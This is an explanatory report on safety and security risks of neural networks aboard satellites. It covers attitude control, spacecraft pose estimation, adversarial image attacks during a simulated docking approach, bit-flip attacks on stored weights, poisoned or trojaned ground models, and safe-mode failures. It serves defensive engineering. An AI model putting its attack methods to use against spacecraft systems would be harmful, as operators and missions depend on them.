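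$$\omega_{\text{satellite}} = \frac{I_{\text{wheel}}}{I_{\text{satellite}}}\;\omega_{\text{wheel}}$$

where *ω* is the speed of rotation and *I* is the moment of inertia, which measures how strongly a body resists turning. The result is about 8 degrees per second on the two short axes and 17 on the long one. From rest, even the worst output could not have reached the monitor's limit. Djebko and colleagues later raised the caps to 1,500 and 700 revolutions per minute. On the long axis, the satellite could then reach 24 degrees per second, so the monitor became necessary there.

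These limits do not protect against false sensor data. In the tests, the satellite calculated its attitude only by adding up gyroscope readings. The team found and corrected an error of 0.76 degrees per second on one axis, which would otherwise have added up to 87 degrees during the 114-second turn. The pointing error reported by the network would have stayed small the whole time, and the rotation would have stayed far below the monitor's limit. A conventional controller with the same gyroscope would have the same problem.

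An attacker could create such an error on purpose. *Silent Subversion* (2026) concerns false sensor data from parts tampered with in the supply chain. A separate sensor that measures the Sun's direction could reveal the error. InnoCube has Sun sensors, but the team did not use them in these experiments.

The InnoCube test shows that a network trained entirely in simulation can control a real satellite. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) also claims that the test shows AI can be reliably applied in safety-critical space missions, but the evidence is too limited to support this. Each experiment could last at most 15 minutes, and InnoCube's normal tasks require a pointing accuracy no tighter than 17 degrees. The university reports several further successes, but even 20 manoeuvres without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is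 below 14 percent. It plans more experiments with InnoCube.

### Finding the position of another spacecraft

To remove debris or repair a satellite, a spacecraft (the chaser) has to approach an object that may be tumbling and may send no signals. The object's *pose* is its position and orientation relative to the chaser. According to *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025), developers usually render training images from a computer model of the target, train a pose-estimation network on the ground and upload its weights to the chaser. *Resilient machine learning in space systems* warns that a wrong pose during docking can cause a collision.

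Rendered images differ from real ones in their light, reflections and noise. Singh, Chenni and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Synthetic–Real Gap*, report that methods that do well on rendered images are much less accurate on real or laboratory images. The gap has since narrowed. Church and Nikolian (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, trained only on rendered images and achieved average orientation errors of 1.17 and 1.56 degrees on two standard sets of laboratory images, compared with 1.75 and 2.66 degrees for the best earlier results they knew of.

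Their network has 840 million parameters. On a small computer of a type that has flown in orbit, one pass takes 134 milliseconds while the board draws 32 watts. But the best accuracy comes from three networks that each process four rotated copies of the image. At 134 milliseconds each, those 12 passes would take 1.6 seconds, during which a chaser closing at 1 metre per second would move 1.6 metres. The accuracy and speed in a safety assessment should therefore come from the same configuration.

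Some developers use a network only to find recognisable points on the target, then calculate the pose with conventional geometry. Khalil, Wang and Aouf (2026), in *Hybrid deep learning based monocular pose estimation for autonomous space docking operations*, add a test that rejects points inconsistent with the others. In simulated docking, the orientation error stayed below 1.14 degrees. The test can catch a few misplaced points but, as with the check on runway features, it could accept a false pose if all the points moved together.

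### Attacks during the approach

Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2025), in *Robust adversarial attacks detection for deep learning based relative pose estimation*, attacked a neural network that estimates a satellite's relative position and orientation during a simulated approach. They trained the network on rendered images of the satellite Jason-1. Its average error on test images was 0.49 metres in position and 0.68 degrees in orientation.

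They changed each image *x* according to

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here *y* is the correct pose, *L* is the network's error, and the gradient ∇<sub>x</sub>*L* gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel increases that error. Every pixel becomes brighter or darker by *ε*, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

In the simulation, the chaser started 60 metres from the satellite and was meant to stop 10 metres away, with a tolerance of 1 metre. The researchers attacked 5, 10, 15 or 20 successive images, beginning at one of six distances, which gave 24 combinations for each attack strength.

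| Change to each pixel, *ε* | Combinations in which the chaser missed its stopping point |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 24 |
| 0.05 | 10 of 24 |
| 0.1 | 2 of 24 |
| 0.3 | 13 of 24 |
| 0.5 | 13 of 24 |

Longer attacks worked better. Across all attack strengths, attacking five images made the chaser miss in 1 of 30 combinations, while attacking 20 images made it miss in 19 of 30. Attacks that began 10 metres from the satellite succeeded in 11 of 20 combinations, but those that began at 60 metres succeeded in 2 of 20, presumably because the chaser had time to correct its course.

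Strangely, a change of 0.05 worked far more often than one of 0.1. Wang and colleagues give only one outcome for each combination, so chance may explain some of the difference, and developers should not treat any single strength as a safe limit. They also count missed stopping points rather than collisions, so the results do not show how often the chaser would have hit the satellite.

The attacker in this experiment needs the network's weights, the correct pose and a way to edit images inside the chaser's computer. Someone with that much access might be able to command the thrusters directly. Putting a pattern on the target would not require access to the computer, but someone would have to do it before launch or during another visit in orbit. Researchers are already studying defences against such patterns, for example Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) in *A Filtering Algorithm for Spacecraft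 Detection to Resist Adversarial Patch Attacks*.

Wang and colleagues trained a second network to detect attacks from changes in how much each internal feature contributes to the estimated pose. It was correct for 99.2 percent of simulated images and 96.3 percent of laboratory images. If the remaining 3.7 percent were all false alarms, an approach with 50 images would have about two of them. To avoid retreating on a false alarm, the chaser would need to wait for several alarms in a row, and a short attack near the target might end by then. The researchers trained and tested the detector on the same type of attack, so it could be less accurate against other types.

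Run-time monitors can instead check what the spacecraft is doing. For the debris-removal system that Farrell and colleagues describe, engineers wrote 20 requirements, including avoiding collisions, touching the target in the right place and applying the right force. Monitors based on these requirements detected faults that the engineers introduced on purpose. Such a monitor needs no information about the attack, but it does need a distance or force measurement that the attack has not falsified.

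### Bit flips in stored weights

Radiation can flip a bit in a satellite's memory, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. If the bit is part of a neural network's weight, the network may give different answers until the bit is corrected.

The effect depends on which bit flips. Many networks store each weight in 32 bits, eight of which hold an exponent. The number 0.5 is 2<sup>−1</sup>, so flipping its highest exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent and produces 2<sup>127</sup>, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which can overwhelm every other number in the calculation. Flipping the lowest bit changes 0.5 by only 0.00000006.

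In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong and colleagues studied single-bit flips in 19 image classifiers. They estimated that 40 to 50 percent of a model's weights contain a bit that can reduce accuracy by more than 10 percent if it flips. If each of these weights has one such bit out of 32, about one in 70 random flips will hit such a bit.

An attacker can choose which bits to flip. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan used a network's gradients to find its most damaging bits. The network stored each weight in 8 bits, which rules out the enormous values that a flipped exponent can cause. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million still reduced its accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 percent, no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories, while flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than 1 percent. Tests with random flips therefore provide little evidence of how a network would withstand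 an attacker who knows its weights and can change them.

Larger networks have more bits for radiation to hit and take longer to replace by radio. The table assumes 32 bits per weight, a flip rate of 1 in 10 million per bit per day, and a slow radio link of 9,600 bits per second. Real flip rates vary greatly with the memory, the shielding and the orbit.

| Network | Weights | Expected flips per day | Transmission time for a new copy |
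|---|---|---|---|
| InnoCube's attitude controller | About 11,000 | 0.04 | 37 seconds |
| Rebuilt cloud detector | 1.3 million | 4 | 72 minutes |
| Church and Nikolian's pose network | 840 million | 2,700 | 32 days |

At 12 minutes per pass, uploading the cloud detector would take six passes, and uploading the pose network would take about 3,900. A satellite that could power the pose network would probably have a faster link, but even at 1 megabit per second the upload would take about 37 passes.

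### Correcting, reloading and checking the weights

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data, commonly 8 for every 64 data bits, which lets the hardware correct one wrong bit in each group and detect two. The computer also has to read through the whole memory regularly, so that it corrects one flipped bit before a second flips in the same group.

Satellites can also reload the weights from a protected copy on board. The expected number of flips just before a reload is

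$$n = \lambda N T$$

where *λ* is the flip rate per bit, *N* is the number of bits and *T* is the time between reloads. For the cloud detector in the table, reloading once a month would allow about 124 flips to accumulate. Reloading once per orbit, about every 95 minutes, would reduce the expected number to 0.3.

A checksum is a short number that the computer calculates from all the weights and compares with a stored value. It reveals almost any accidental change but does not correct it, so a failed check should trigger a reload of the weights.

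These measures work well against radiation but less well against an attacker. If malicious software changes a weight through a normal memory write, the hardware calculates matching check bits for the new value, so error correction detects no error. Reloading the weights removes the false value only if the attacker has not also changed the stored copy. An ordinary checksum on that copy offers little protection because the attacker can replace it too. A digital signature is stronger because nobody can forge it without the secret key, which can stay on the ground. The satellite must still protect the program that checks the signature.

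### Attacks through the radio link and the ground

Engineers have to diagnose and repair a satellite in orbit through its radio link, which an attacker may also be using. They cannot bring it back to replace its memory or inspect its computer for tampering. At first, InnoCube's team could run its experiments only during passes of up to 12 minutes, because the satellite could not yet carry out a list of commands on its own.

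In April 2023 ESA let a team from the French company Thales attack its experimental satellite OPS-SAT. The team started with an experimenter's ordinary access rights, then exploited software weaknesses to introduce malicious code that could alter the camera's images and hide selected places in them. ESA kept control of the satellite throughout. OPS-SAT was designed to run other people's software, so the exercise is most relevant to satellites that host outside applications, as many satellites used for AI experiments do.

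*Space Odyssey* (Willbold et al., 2023) examined the firmware of three research and university satellites, including OPS-SAT. The researchers found serious vulnerabilities in all three and often a lack of proper protection against unauthorised access. The sample is small, and commercial or military satellites may be better protected.

Attackers can also target the models that control centres on the ground use to predict a satellite's condition, detect faults and plan its work. According to *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), engineers at ESA's operations centre identified the poisoning of these models as one of the main real threats to AI in space operations. An attacker might change the satellite's data on its way to the ground or in storage. A new mission phase or an unusual series of commands can distort the data in a similar way. ESA therefore set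 up a competition to reconstruct the triggers hidden in such models, so that experts could judge whether a suspicious pattern was hostile.

Satellites could also train a shared model by exchanging small updates instead of raw data. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) warns that a malicious update can look like a legitimate one that arrived late, and updates are often late because satellites lose contact. *What is Cybersecurity in Space?* (2025) notes that nobody has tested this kind of training under radiation, power cuts or week-long gaps in contact. Until someone does, it is safer to train on the ground, freeze the model and repeat the safety tests before each upload.

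### When safe mode does not protect the satellite

Most satellites have a safe mode for serious faults. The satellite stops its normal work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, keeps a radio receiver on and waits for instructions. If safe mode is the fallback for a faulty AI component, it should not need that component's output.

Safe mode can fail if it relies on the same wrong information as the system it backs up. The Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi broke apart in 2016, with no AI involved. Its attitude system wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating and used the reaction wheels to stop the rotation, which made the satellite spin. Safe mode then fired the thrusters with incorrect settings that operators had uploaded a few weeks earlier. The satellite spun faster until parts of it tore off. Developers should therefore test safe mode with false sensor data and repeat the test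 whenever they upload new settings.

Safe mode can be dangerous near another spacecraft. A chaser that is 10 metres away and closing at 1 metre per second will hit the target in 10 seconds if it only shuts down its thrusters. Designers can choose an approach path that misses the target if the thrusters stop. In the last few metres, even a safe path to the docking point ends in contact, so they can add an automatic retreat. The retreat needs its own distance sensor because the pose network may have failed.

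An attacker might also want the satellite to enter safe mode. If false images or messages trigger it repeatedly, the satellite survives but does no work. Some satellites also reduce their security in safe mode so that the ground can regain contact more easily, for instance by accepting unencrypted commands. An attacker could cause a harmless fault to trigger safe mode, then send malicious commands.

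### Standards, the SPARTA catalogue and the EU Space Act

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes the standards that ESA uses in its projects. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) advises developers on how to build and verify reliable machine-learning functions. An ECSS handbook offers guidance rather than requirements, so a customer who wants a developer to follow it has to say so in the contract.

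The general ECSS standards still apply to an AI component. They classify a minor reduction in what the mission achieves as the least severe consequence, loss of the mission as critical, and loss of life or severe environmental harm as catastrophic. A cloud detector that discards a few clear images would be in the least severe category. An attitude control error that can make the satellite lose power would be critical unless a reliable fallback takes over, and an error by a pose network used near a crewed space station could be catastrophic.

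The Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, publishes SPARTA, a catalogue of techniques for attacking spacecraft and possible countermeasures. The techniques include poisoning training data, altering values in memory, supplying false sensor data and exploiting the weaker protection of some satellites in safe mode. SPARTA sets no requirements, but developers can use it to fill in the rows of an attack table.

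The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, would create binding duties, but it still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council. Under the Commission's text, the rules would apply from 1 January 2030. The proposal covers collision avoidance, debris and the cybersecurity of satellites and their ground systems. Its security rules would help against altered weights and unauthorised commands, but it contains no test designed for trained models. An operator could therefore secure the upload of a cloud detector without checking whether a painted field can cause it to make errors.
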